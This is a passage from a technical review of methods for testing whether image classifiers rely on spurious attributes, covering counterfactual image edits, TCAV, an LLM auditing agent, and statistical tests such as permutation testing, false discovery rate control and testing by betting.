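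Because the effect is an average, it can be zero even when the model depends on trees. This happens, for example, if adding trees raises the score by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. An auditor should therefore also look at the change in each picture.

### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues tested their measure on pictures of a single red or green bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position or width, so they could calculate the effect of colour exactly.

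In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer when a bar changed colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet colour scored 1.0, the highest possible, on an established measure called TCAV.

TCAV is a sensitivity score, not a fitted weight. As Bjøru and colleagues describe it, the auditor first trains a linear classifier to separate pictures with the attribute from pictures without it, using the activity in one of the network's internal layers. The classifier's coefficients define a direction that represents the attribute. For each picture, the auditor then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would. A score of 1.0 therefore means that the step raises the class score for every picture,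 though the increase may be very small. Goyal and colleagues think that the correlation between colour and class probably made the TCAV score misleading.

The experiment shows that a number computed from pictures in which colour and class go together can reach its maximum even if changing the colour does nothing. It does not show that a fitted weight for colour would also have been high. But colour could likewise get a high weight in a surrogate that predicts the labels of these bars if the surrogate's score for orientation were imperfect, because colour would then help it predict the labels.

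It would be wrong to conclude that networks simply ignore such patterns. Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with other proportions:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | Difference by filtering | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

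The first row is close to what a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce. Horizontal bars make up 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones, so filtering gives a difference of 0.2 even if colour plays no part. In the last row, the network relies heavily on colour. The TCAV score was at its maximum both there and at 90%, where the effect was zero, so an auditor who saw only the score could not have told the two networks apart.

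How much an added object affects a classifier depends on how strongly the object is correlated with a class and on how hard the classes are to tell apart without it. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes they picked because they are easy to confuse. The object's effect was 0.13 when it appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, and 0.69 when it appeared in 99% and 1%. With classes that were easy to tell apart, the classifiers tended not to use the object, and its effect was zero.

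### Faces that differ in chosen respects

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to a well-known 2018 finding by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. Buolamwini and Gebru's test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa.

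The difference in errors was real, but the portraits alone could not show its cause. Almost none of the light-skinned women in them have short hair, so skin colour and hair length are correlated. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man would make more mistakes on the dark-skinned women even if skin colour had no effect on its output.

To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces that differ in chosen respects. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 of its faces for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length, and linear models fitted to the ratings gave a direction for each attribute in the space of possible lists. Moving along the direction for hair length changed the hair, but at first it also made faces with shorter hair look more masculine. The researchers largely removed this side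 effect by making each direction perpendicular to the directions for the other attributes.

The researchers then made 1,000 "transects", sets of eight faces that cover every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. The generator does not always produce what its settings specify. In one case it was set to produce a woman and the annotators saw a man. Annotators therefore rated all 8,000 faces, with five people judging each attribute, and the analysis used their ratings. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

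They tested two gender classifiers of their own, which made the same pattern of errors on the parliament portraits as the commercial programs. On the matched faces, both made more mistakes on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but changing the skin colour had no consistent effect. In a regression that predicted errors from all the rated attributes, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, and skin colour had a negligible one. The paper plots the effects as changes in the log odds of an error but doesn't state the values, so it supports the contrast between skin colour and the other attributes better than it supports any particular effect size.

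The original finding still holds, since the errors fall on dark-skinned women in portraits like these whatever causes them, and Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial programs. The results on the portraits suggest fixing the errors by adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, but the experiment suggests adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races.

### Correlated attributes that a classifier does not use together

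An auditor can choose an attribute to change only if they have thought of it. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, start from the classifier instead. They encode a photograph of a face as a list of numbers, then shift the numbers in whatever direction most lowers the classifier's output until it has dropped by 0.6 or begins to rise again. Turning the numbers back into a picture gives a counterfactual, a version of the same face without the features the classifier was using.

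They then show both versions to classifiers for other attributes. If the output for "pointy nose" falls by 0.6 and the output for "smiling" falls by 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 1 means the two outputs change by about the same amount, and a value near 0 means the second output hardly changes.

They averaged this over 400 pictures per class. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in both the training labels and the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change between them was low, so removing the features behind one prediction had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are weakly correlated in the labels and predictions, but the relative change between them was high. This suggests that a classifier can link two attributes even when they are only weakly correlated in the training data.

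As a check, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known flaw by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". In their example picture, the relative change between this classifier and the eyebrow classifier was 0.97, compared with 0.01 for the unaltered smile classifier.

The result for "pointy nose" still does not prove a dependency on smiling, because the second classifier may respond to something other than the attribute in its name. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their output when a picture shows a beach. Swapping a farm for a beach would lower both outputs, although neither classifier depends on the other's animal.

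### An agent that designs the experiments

All this takes a lot of human work. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave the work to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools. Claude can look up the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures from a description, edit existing ones, and run the audited model on any of them. It proposes attributes that might matter, tests them, revises its list and reaches a conclusion, for example that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

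The agent must then check its conclusion. A separate copy of the language model describes new pictures, some with the suspected attribute and some without, and an image generator makes pictures from those descriptions. If the audited model's scores for the two groups are too close, the agent looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts again. In the teddy bear case, it found that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational. The agent can run up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

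To test whether such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of planted dependency, including colour, material, setting and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the planted attribute. For instance, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird anywhere else.

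The paper's account of the size of the reduction seems inconsistent. In the main description, the score is multiplied by a factor *α* when the attribute is missing, and higher values of *α* stand for stronger reliance. But multiplying by a higher *α* lowers the score less: a bird's score of 0.80 would fall to 0.72 at *α* = 0.9 and to 0.40 at *α* = 0.5. The appendix is consistent with multiplication in treating *α* = 1 as no reduction, but not in treating values up to 0.3 as mild reductions and values above 0.5 as severe. The results make most sense if *α* is the share of the score that the model loses, so that 0.80 falls to 0.08 at *α* = 0.9. Li and colleagues treat 0.9 as the strong setting, and the agent's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better there than at 0.5, as one would expect with a stronger dependency.

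The researchers compared the agent with three other methods. The first describes what the highest-scoring photographs have in common and runs no experiments. The second runs experiments but does not check its conclusion, and the third picks the best of ten runs of the second. The agent's conclusions predicted the audited models' behaviour better than those of any other method. Its lead was smaller when a language model judged which description was closer to the truth. At the strong setting, the agent won between 59% and 62% of these comparisons, depending on the other method, where 50% would mean no difference. By this measure, the method that never changed an image was not much worse than the agent.

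The check made more difference when a model had two planted attributes. When the model required both attributes, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases, while the version without the check never did. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in only one of five cases. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stops searching once it has found one.

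They also ran the agent on two existing models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. For four of its findings, these are the average scores for pictures with and without the attribute:

| Object and suspected attribute | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| teacher, classroom (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| scientist, laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
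| biker, pose (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| pedestrian, crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The scores are higher with the attribute in every row, but neither column compares two versions of the same picture. The generated pictures vary in everything except the attribute, and the real photographs come from sorting a collection, so this check is closer to filtering pictures by the attribute than to setting it within a picture. The gap for pedestrians is twice as large in the real photographs as in the generated ones. Pedestrians on crosswalks may tend to be nearer and less hidden than those elsewhere, which would raise the score even if the crosswalk itself had no effect. The agent can edit pictures during its search, so it may have better evidence than these averages, but the averages alone do not isolate the attribute.

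### Letting the weights choose what to change

Spurious Attribute Probing stops once it has found a high weight, but an auditor can also use weights to decide which changes to the image are worth trying. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's space, each meant to represent one visual feature.

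They first fit a linear surrogate that predicts the audited classifier's output from the directions, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The directions with nonzero weights are the candidates. For each picture and candidate, they raise or lower that one feature as far as it ranges in real data and calculate whether the surrogate's prediction would change. If it would, they turn the altered representation back into a picture and run the audited classifier on it. They count a flip as verified only if the classifier's prediction changes and re-encoding the new picture shows that the feature rose or fell as intended.

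One test used a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats with a planted dependency on water jets. The surrogate predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction. The real classifier changed its answer in 109 cases, and 92 passed the second check. The surrogate's second-highest prediction was 309 flips, for a direction that an automatic labelling program had named "hertfordshire", but only 4 of them passed.

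A classifier may depend on a feature even when the flip fails. The surrogate may be wrong, or the decoder may have failed to draw the change. Bender and colleagues report that far fewer predicted flips still occur after the drawing step with ImageNet pictures than with faces, so the figure of 4 may be an underestimate.

They also examined a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars and had no planted flaw. Graffiti was among the few features with verified flips, so an intervention test on at least one classifier now supports the suspicion that Neuhaus and colleagues raised about graffiti, which Chen and colleagues found again among the weights. "Rail tracks" had even more verified flips, 40, but the edited pictures show that the name is misleading. The direction stands for a central view down a receding track, and the edit often redraws the whole scene, sometimes leaving no car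 in it. The classifier evidently responds to something in such scenes, but the test does not show that it responds to the rails.

Retraining provides a check on real photographs. Bender and colleagues retrained the fireboat classifier on edited pictures in which only a spurious feature had changed, leaving the correct label the same. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one. If the classifier had been relying on the jet instead of the boat, one would expect accuracy to improve mostly on photographs without a jet, as it did.

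*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes another automated search that edits one feature at a time. In its tests, a vision transformer and a ResNet of similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features. The transformer relied more on coarse cues spread over the whole picture, and the ResNet more on finer details.

### How far to trust an edited picture

Image generators learn from photographs, so they pick up the correlations that the auditor wants to break. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, their generator often gave him a beard as well, which is a likely reason long hair did not raise the error rate for men. When they changed a dark-skinned man's face into a woman's, it tended to add earrings. Human annotation works well for correcting side effects that someone has thought to look for. Annotators had rated facial hair, so the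 regression could allow for the beards, but the researchers noticed the earrings only after the annotation was complete, and nothing in the analysis corrects for them.

Editors that follow written instructions have the same weakness. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested one and found that its results depended heavily on the wording of the request and that it changed attributes it wasn't asked to change. Li and colleagues tested how such bias affects an audit by varying how often their agent's image generator drew a man when asked for "a person", from never to always. The agent was studying a tie detector that depends on the presence of a man. It reached the right conclusion every time, but it took more rounds when the generator favoured men. A generator that always draws a man with a tie can't show how the detector responds to a tie without a man.

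An edit can also add artifacts to the image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows an older method that was meant to add a smile but gave the face glowing teeth. If a classifier's output changes after that edit, we can't tell whether the smile or the glow caused the change.

Auditors have several controls for this. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region an edit should affect and accepts the edit only if enough changes inside that region and very little changes outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editor processes a picture with no change requested, so any difference must come from the editor. If this alone lowered the score for "mountain bike" by 0.05,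 a drop of 0.06 after removing the trees would mean little. Replacing something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a parked van, would give a stricter comparison, because it disturbs the picture as much as removing the trees does. Both papers test models that answer questions about pictures, but the controls would work equally well for a classifier.

Goyal and colleagues propose two further checks, which they tried on coloured digits. The first measures the effect of the digit itself, which should be large, and they got 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second measures the effect of a meaningless mark added at random to half of the pictures. This effect should be zero, and they got 0.003. They note that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct, but failing one suggests that it is badly wrong.

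Because they knew the exact effect for the bars, they could also check a generator's estimates against it. Generating both versions of a picture from scratch worked well, giving estimates of 0.59 and 0.44 for two networks where the true effects of colour were 0.58 and 0.39. Editing an existing picture gave 0.30 and 0.04 for the same networks. The second network's substantial dependence on colour almost disappeared from the estimate because of how the researchers made the pictures. Much of the worry about edited pictures concerns false alarms, but a weak edit can just as easily hide a real dependency.

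Critics may doubt that a classifier's response to an edited picture tells us anything when the picture looks like nothing a camera would produce. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) replies that a picture used in an audit need not be medically plausible, because the audit is about the classifier and not the disease. That is a fair answer if the question is what the classifier computes, but it is less convincing when the auditor wants to name the attribute responsible. Bender and colleagues found that a competing method reliably flipped the predictions of face classifiers, but often by adding masks and textures that no longer looked like parts of a face. These flips show that the changed pixels affect the prediction, but they aren't evidence about the effect of an attribute such as hair colour.

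An auditor can avoid editing artifacts by testing the classifier on a counter group of real photographs that show bikes without trees and trees without bikes. These photographs differ in more than the trees, so this method has the same weakness as filtering. But editing artifacts can't affect its results, just as differences between photographs, such as lighting, can't explain a change between two edited versions of the same scene. If both methods suggest that the classifier depends on trees, the evidence is much stronger than either result alone.

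The hardest objection is that some attributes cannot change alone. Goyal and colleagues assume that one attribute can change while the others stay the same, but concede that this may fail when attributes exclude each other. A scene can't become a beach and remain a forest. Removing a forest also requires deciding what to put in its place, and Li and colleagues instruct their agent to ask for replacements rather than removals. The classifier's score might fall by 0.3 when a beach replaces the forest but not change when a meadow does. Goyal and colleagues offer a version of their measure averaged over the alternatives, but someone still has to decide which alternatives to include.

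In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase attributes from the model's internal representation instead of editing the image. They look for the smallest sets of attributes whose removal changes the model's answer. This avoids side effects of image editing, such as glowing teeth or gaps that must be filled, and it can find attributes that matter only in combination. But they acknowledge that erasing one attribute may also alter the strength of others, so changing one thing at a time is still difficult.

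Auditors can at least report how often they failed to make the change they wanted. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026), which studies how safe a street looks to a model, accepts an edit only if it shows the same place, stays within the intended area, looks realistic and makes the intended change. The method drops a change if no edit passes within a fixed number of tries, and the paper reports the share of proposed changes that survive. A dropped change is not evidence that the model lacks the dependency, because the dependency was never tested.

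## The view that coincidence must be ruled out by statistical tests

An auditor who checks hundreds of attributes will find some striking patterns by chance, whether by reading weights or editing images. Some researchers therefore hold that an attribute should count as important only if a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Their argument is strongest when there are few training images.

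### How much chance can do with 16 pictures

Like the clouds in the earlier example, rarer attributes can cluster in one class by luck. Suppose that 20% of all photographs contain a fence, whatever their class, and that a classifier again learns each class from 16 pictures. On average, about three of the 16 mountain bike pictures will contain a fence. The probability that at least eight of them do is

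P(*X* ≥ 8) = Σ<sub>k = 8…16</sub> C(16, *k*) · 0.2<sup>k</sup> · 0.8<sup>16−k</sup> ≈ 0.0070,

where C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 16. Most of the total comes from the first two terms, 0.0055 for exactly eight pictures and 0.0012 for exactly nine.

With 20 classes and 50 attributes as common as fences, an audit covers 1,000 pairs, so the auditor should expect about seven such coincidences. Larger samples make them much rarer:

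| Pictures per class | Pictures with a fence | Probability by chance | Expected among 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least 8 | 0.70% | 7 |
| 32 | at least 16 | 0.014% | 0.14 |
| 64 | at least 32 | 0.000008% | 0.00008 |

Smaller coincidences would still occur with 64 pictures per class. In about seven pairs in 1,000, the attribute would appear in roughly a third of the pictures instead of a fifth.

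A linear layer fitted to the 16 pictures will tend to give "fence" a positive weight for "mountain bike", because that improves its predictions on those pictures. It would do the same if fences were more common around bikes in general. The 16 pictures could be identical in both cases, so the weight cannot be used to tell a lasting correlation from a coincidence. Coincidences of this kind would tend to receive high weights, whereas Tian and colleagues take a low weight as a sign of coincidence.

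### When the model has learned the coincidence

Fresh photographs of mountain bikes would soon show that fences are no more common around bikes than elsewhere. But the classifier might still associate fences with bikes, because it learned from the original 16 pictures.

Yang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which had a small pattern planted in the top left corner, and recorded the largest weight leading out of each pixel. The corner pixels had little weight when no training pictures carried the pattern, and their weights grew as 10, 100 and then 2,000 pictures carried it. These weights accurately reflected what the network had learned, although the pattern had nothing to do with the digit.

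The auditor therefore has to decide what to test. Refitting a surrogate to the correct labels of new pictures tests whether fences and bikes appear together in general. To find out whether the classifier uses fences, the auditor needs the classifier's outputs.

### Finding out what chance produces

To estimate how large a weight chance alone can produce, an auditor can shuffle the labels among the pictures so that only chance links them. The auditor then refits the layer, records the weight of "fence" for "mountain bike", and repeats this many times. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if only chance is at work. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a weight at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

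With 999 shuffles, no *p*-value can be lower than 0.001, which may be too coarse when there are many attributes. *LaVCa* (2025), a study of how well a model predicts activity in small regions of the visual cortex, deals with this by pooling. It shuffles the activity measurements 1,000 times and compares each region's real score with the shuffled scores of all *N* regions:

*p* = (number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one + 1) / (1,000 × *N* + 1).

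Pooling attribute weights in the same way would be riskier, because a rare attribute may receive larger weights by chance than a common one, and pooling would hide that difference.

Shuffling also breaks every link between pictures and labels at once, including the link between bikes and wheels. A weight that exceeds those from shuffled data probably does not come from a dataset whose labels are unrelated to its pictures, but this is little evidence about whether "trees" contributes anything beyond "wheels". The test also does not rule out confounding, because trees do appear more often behind mountain bikes and their weight should therefore exceed the shuffled weights.

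Repeating the audit on new pictures is simpler. Each of the seven coincidences has a 0.7% chance of appearing in at least eight of 16 new pictures, so the expected number that do is about 0.05. If fences really appeared in 60% of bike pictures, they would meet that threshold about 86% of the time.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's behaviour. A language model agent looks for conditions under which another model does badly, such as background colours that lower its accuracy at reflecting a pattern across a vertical axis. Each of the agent's hypotheses must then pass a test on 100 fresh probes. This removes the advantage of a lucky first sample, but the agent can still repeat its own mistakes, such as a flawed way of grading the answers, because it carries out both the search and the verification.

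Even with fresh pictures, running many tests can produce many false findings. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs are real associations and a test at the usual 5% level detects 40 of them. It will also flag about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of its findings will be false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings.

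An older and stricter approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *LaVCa* uses, controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the *p*-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m* and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. It then reports the last attribute that falls within its limit and every attribute above it in the list. Here are the five lowest *p*-values from an invented audit of ten attributes:

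| Attribute | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| trail | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| helmet | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| road | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| fence | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report all five attributes. The Bonferroni correction keeps only trees and trail, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also keeps helmet and road. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee on the false discovery rate holds when the tests are independent and under some forms of dependence, but not all.

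Many tools for explaining networks lack such a safeguard. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) notes that TCAV and similar methods rank internal features without reporting statistical confidence, and that a 2023 method by Bykov and others tests each unit of a network at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests.

### Comparing pictures with the same label

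A test of the classifier's own outputs can have the same weakness as filtering. Pictures with trees contain more bikes, so even a bike classifier that ignores trees gives those pictures higher scores. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) proves that, in a simple model of biased data, the best possible classifier is not independent of the biasing attribute but becomes independent of it once the true label is held fixed.

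Holding the label fixed also shows a difference between the earlier models A and B, which looked almost equally dependent on trees under filtering. Among pictures that all contain a bike, only model B's output varies much with the trees.

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a general test. They count an attribute as relevant if the classifier's output still varies with it among pictures with the same true label. They first tried the test on tiny noisy images of a box or a cross, using a network that could detect only one small pattern. Seven patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so each perfectly predicted the class.

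The strength of each of the seven patterns was almost perfectly correlated with the network's output (squared correlation between 0.978 and 1). A test that held the class fixed picked out only one pattern (*p* < 0.001), while the other six had *p*-values of 0.38 or more. Inspecting the network's only filter confirmed this result. The test worked because noise made each pattern slightly stronger or weaker from one box to the next, and the output followed the strength of only one of them.

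The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and it can handle attributes that are hard to edit. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry, since making a lesion less symmetric would also change its area, its border and probably its average colour. In their test of a skin-lesion classifier, symmetry was relevant to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (*p* = 0.022), but they found no evidence that it was relevant to the score for melanoma (*p* = 0.632).

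They also tested an object recogniser on 80 classes of everyday objects, using a strict significance level of 0.001 because they ran many tests. The object's vertical position was relevant for 51 classes and its horizontal position for 10. This difference makes sense because the recogniser's developers had randomly flipped the training pictures from left to right.

To infer that an attribute causes the output because the output varies with it is to assume that the true label is the only common cause of the two. This is often doubtful for photographs. An object low in the picture may also be nearer to the camera and therefore larger, and the recogniser may respond to its size. Likewise, mountain bikes may be muddier in pictures with trees than in pictures without them. A classifier that relied on mud would then appear to rely on trees, even among pictures that all contain a bike.

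In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) tested two models that predict from drone pictures whether a cauliflower is ready for harvest. Both models' outputs varied with the diameter of the head, which farmers use to judge readiness, even though leaves often hide the head. Both also varied with the brightness of the picture. One model's output varied with the recording date too, but the other's, which had been corrected in a further step, did not.

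Brightness and date are correlated because the weather differed between recording days, and a later date also means an older plant. The tests held only the correct label fixed, so they can't determine whether the first model was using brightness, date or plant age. The negative results for weeds and plant position also don't show that the models ignore these attributes, because the test set had only 194 pictures and the tests could easily have missed a small effect.

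The pictures used in an audit can create an association that the model did not learn. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without any microscope lens in view, so it could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma pictures used for the audit. A linear probe, which measures how well an attribute can be read from a network's internal layers, gave the lens more importance as they pasted it into more melanoma pictures. At the highest setting, the lens received up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method credits an attribute only with variation that stronger attributes and the class do not explain, and it kept the lens below 1%.

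Rane and colleagues' second example, a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, shows the difference between a significant result and an important one. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a test that held age and seven other attributes fixed found no significant link between employment and the estimate. The same test did find a significant link with reaction time, even after correction for eight tests. But when they tried the network on people chosen so that relying on reaction time would increase its error, the average error rose by only 0.010 years, or about four days, which was not significant. With enough pictures, a test would also find model A's dependence on trees significant, although the model's output changes by only 0.02.

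### Three kinds of importance

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, also test a model's own outputs, but they hold other attributes fixed instead of the label. Their tests use a vision-language model as it is, without a surrogate, and relate its output for a class to attribute scores calculated from the same internal representation of the image.

An attribute has marginal importance if the output and the attribute score are statistically dependent across a collection of pictures. "Stick" could have marginal importance for "dog" because dogs often carry sticks. An attribute has conditional importance only if it carries information about the output that the other attributes on the list do not. "Stick" may add no information about the output once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known.

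Importance can also be specific to one picture. To test whether "stick" is important for a photograph with known scores for "tail" and "paws", Teneggi and Sulam draw internal representations of other real pictures with similar scores for those two attributes and record the model's outputs. They then repeat this with pictures that also have a similar score for "stick". If the two sets of outputs have different distributions, "stick" is important for that photograph.

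Checking that two directions are perpendicular cannot replace a statistical test of independence. In a linear classifier, both the class and the attribute correspond to directions. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in a space of at least three dimensions, the output can depend on the attribute even when these directions are perpendicular. For example, if representations are spread evenly over a sphere, the coordinates lie along perpendicular directions, but their squares must add up to 1. A first coordinate of 0.9 therefore forces the second to lie between −0.44 and 0.44.

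A test of marginal importance can also miss a real dependency. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores for trees, sky and wheels, and in a set of pictures every increase in trees comes with an equal loss of sky. The classifier's output will not vary with trees across those pictures, although adding trees while keeping the sky the same would raise it.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam test conditional importance by building on the conditional randomization test, which Candès and others introduced in 2018. For each picture, they replace the score for "stick" with one drawn at random from the scores typical of pictures with the same "tail" and "paws" scores. If "stick" adds no information about the output, the records with real scores and those with substitutes should be statistically indistinguishable.

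The test checks only whether the real stick scores are more closely associated with the model's recorded outputs than substitute scores are. Substituting scores is not an intervention, because nobody puts a stick into the picture or runs the model again.

Teneggi and Sulam measure the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets, one picture at a time, that the real and substituted records differ. The gambler starts with a wealth of *K*<sub>0</sub> = 1, and after picture *t* has

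*K*<sub>t</sub> = *K*<sub>t−1</sub> · (1 + *v*<sub>t</sub>*κ*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *v*<sub>t</sub> is the betting fraction, which the gambler chooses before knowing the result, and *κ*<sub>t</sub> is the payoff, a number between −1 and 1. The payoff is positive when the real record looks more like earlier real records than its substitute does, with both likenesses measured relative to earlier substituted records. If "stick" adds nothing, the payoffs average zero and the gambler cannot make money in the long run.

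The auditor stops the test and declares the attribute important as soon as the wealth reaches 1/*α* times the starting sum, which is 20 times for a false-positive rate of *α* = 5%. The probability that a gambler in a fair game ever multiplies the starting sum by 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor may check the wealth after every picture. Checking an ordinary *p*-value repeatedly and stopping at the first one below 0.05 would produce far more false positives.

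The test ends sooner when the dependence is stronger. If every bet had a fraction of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4, the wealth would grow by 20% per picture and pass 20 after 17 pictures. With a payoff of 0.1, it would take 62 pictures. Teneggi and Sulam rank attributes by this stopping time, although they have no statistical guarantee for the ranking. A short stopping time means that the dependence is easy to detect, but not necessarily that changing the attribute would change the output much.

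Testing *m* attributes requires a higher threshold to control the false discovery rate. The first attribute must reach a wealth of *m*/*α*, the second *m*/(2*α*), the third *m*/(3*α*) and so on. With 20 attributes and *α* = 5%, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and about 133. These thresholds control the false discovery rate however the tests depend on each other, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not guarantee.

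### Digits, animals and birds

In simulations where the right answer was known, the tests kept false positives within the 5% limit and stopped sooner as the dependence grew stronger. But the conditional test never detected the dependence, however strong, when it used a linear kernel to measure similarity between records. It did detect it with a more flexible kernel. An attribute may therefore go unflagged because the test was poorly chosen.

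Teneggi and Sulam next trained a network to count coloured digits in a grid and tested what its count of red threes depended on. The network counted with more than 99% accuracy. They had designed the pictures so that blue twos and purple sevens were unrelated to red threes, and the tests confirmed this. Blue zeros were related to red threes only through green fives, and the conditional test correctly found that the blue zeros added nothing. With only 100 pictures, however, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

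The finding that green fives are important may not mean that the network uses them to count red threes. An extra red three was much more likely (90% against 10%) when the number of green fives multiplied by the number of orange threes was at least three. The network's count would therefore vary with the green fives even if it counted only red threes, and its accuracy suggests that it did count only those. Adding another green five to a picture would probably not change the count. Teneggi and Sulam criticise a heatmap method for highlighting only the red threes, but the heatmap may well show correctly what the count causally depends on.

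They then applied the tests to eight vision-language models, using animal photographs from the AwA2 dataset. For each of ten species, they took ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. They ranked the 20 attributes by each test and by the absolute weights of a linear surrogate, and checked how many of the top ten the species has. On average, the species had 65% of the top ten attributes when ranked by the marginal test, 57% by the conditional test and 53% by the weights.

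A random order would get 50%, so the weights did barely better than guessing, and the conditional test did only slightly better than the weights. The measure is imperfect, because a model need not use every attribute an animal has, and some attributes, such as "old world", are not visible. The rankings from the tests did agree more between models, at 0.50 and 0.46 compared with 0.36 for the weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

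The results look much better for single pictures of birds from the CUB collection. The test separated important attributes from unimportant ones with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed attributes and false alarms. The task was easier, though, because Teneggi and Sulam used human annotations instead of a model's attribute scores and compared the seven most distinctive attributes present in each bird with seven random absent ones. The score fell to 0.88 when they held four other attributes fixed instead of one or two, since each attribute held fixed leaves less for the tested one to add.

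Imagenette, a set of ten easily separated ImageNet classes, has no attribute annotations to check against. The most useful result on it is that "fishing" was important for one photograph of an English springer (a breed of dog) in water, though it may have no importance for the class as a whole. Teneggi and Sulam also found that a word could have a high weight in SpLiCe, which describes a picture as a weighted mixture of words, without being statistically important for the model's prediction.

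### What the auditor holds fixed

The result of a conditional test depends on which attributes are listed. If the list omits "tail" and "paws", "stick" may appear important for "dog". If it contains "forest" and "woodland", "trees" may appear unimportant even for a classifier that relies heavily on trees, because those two attributes carry the same information.

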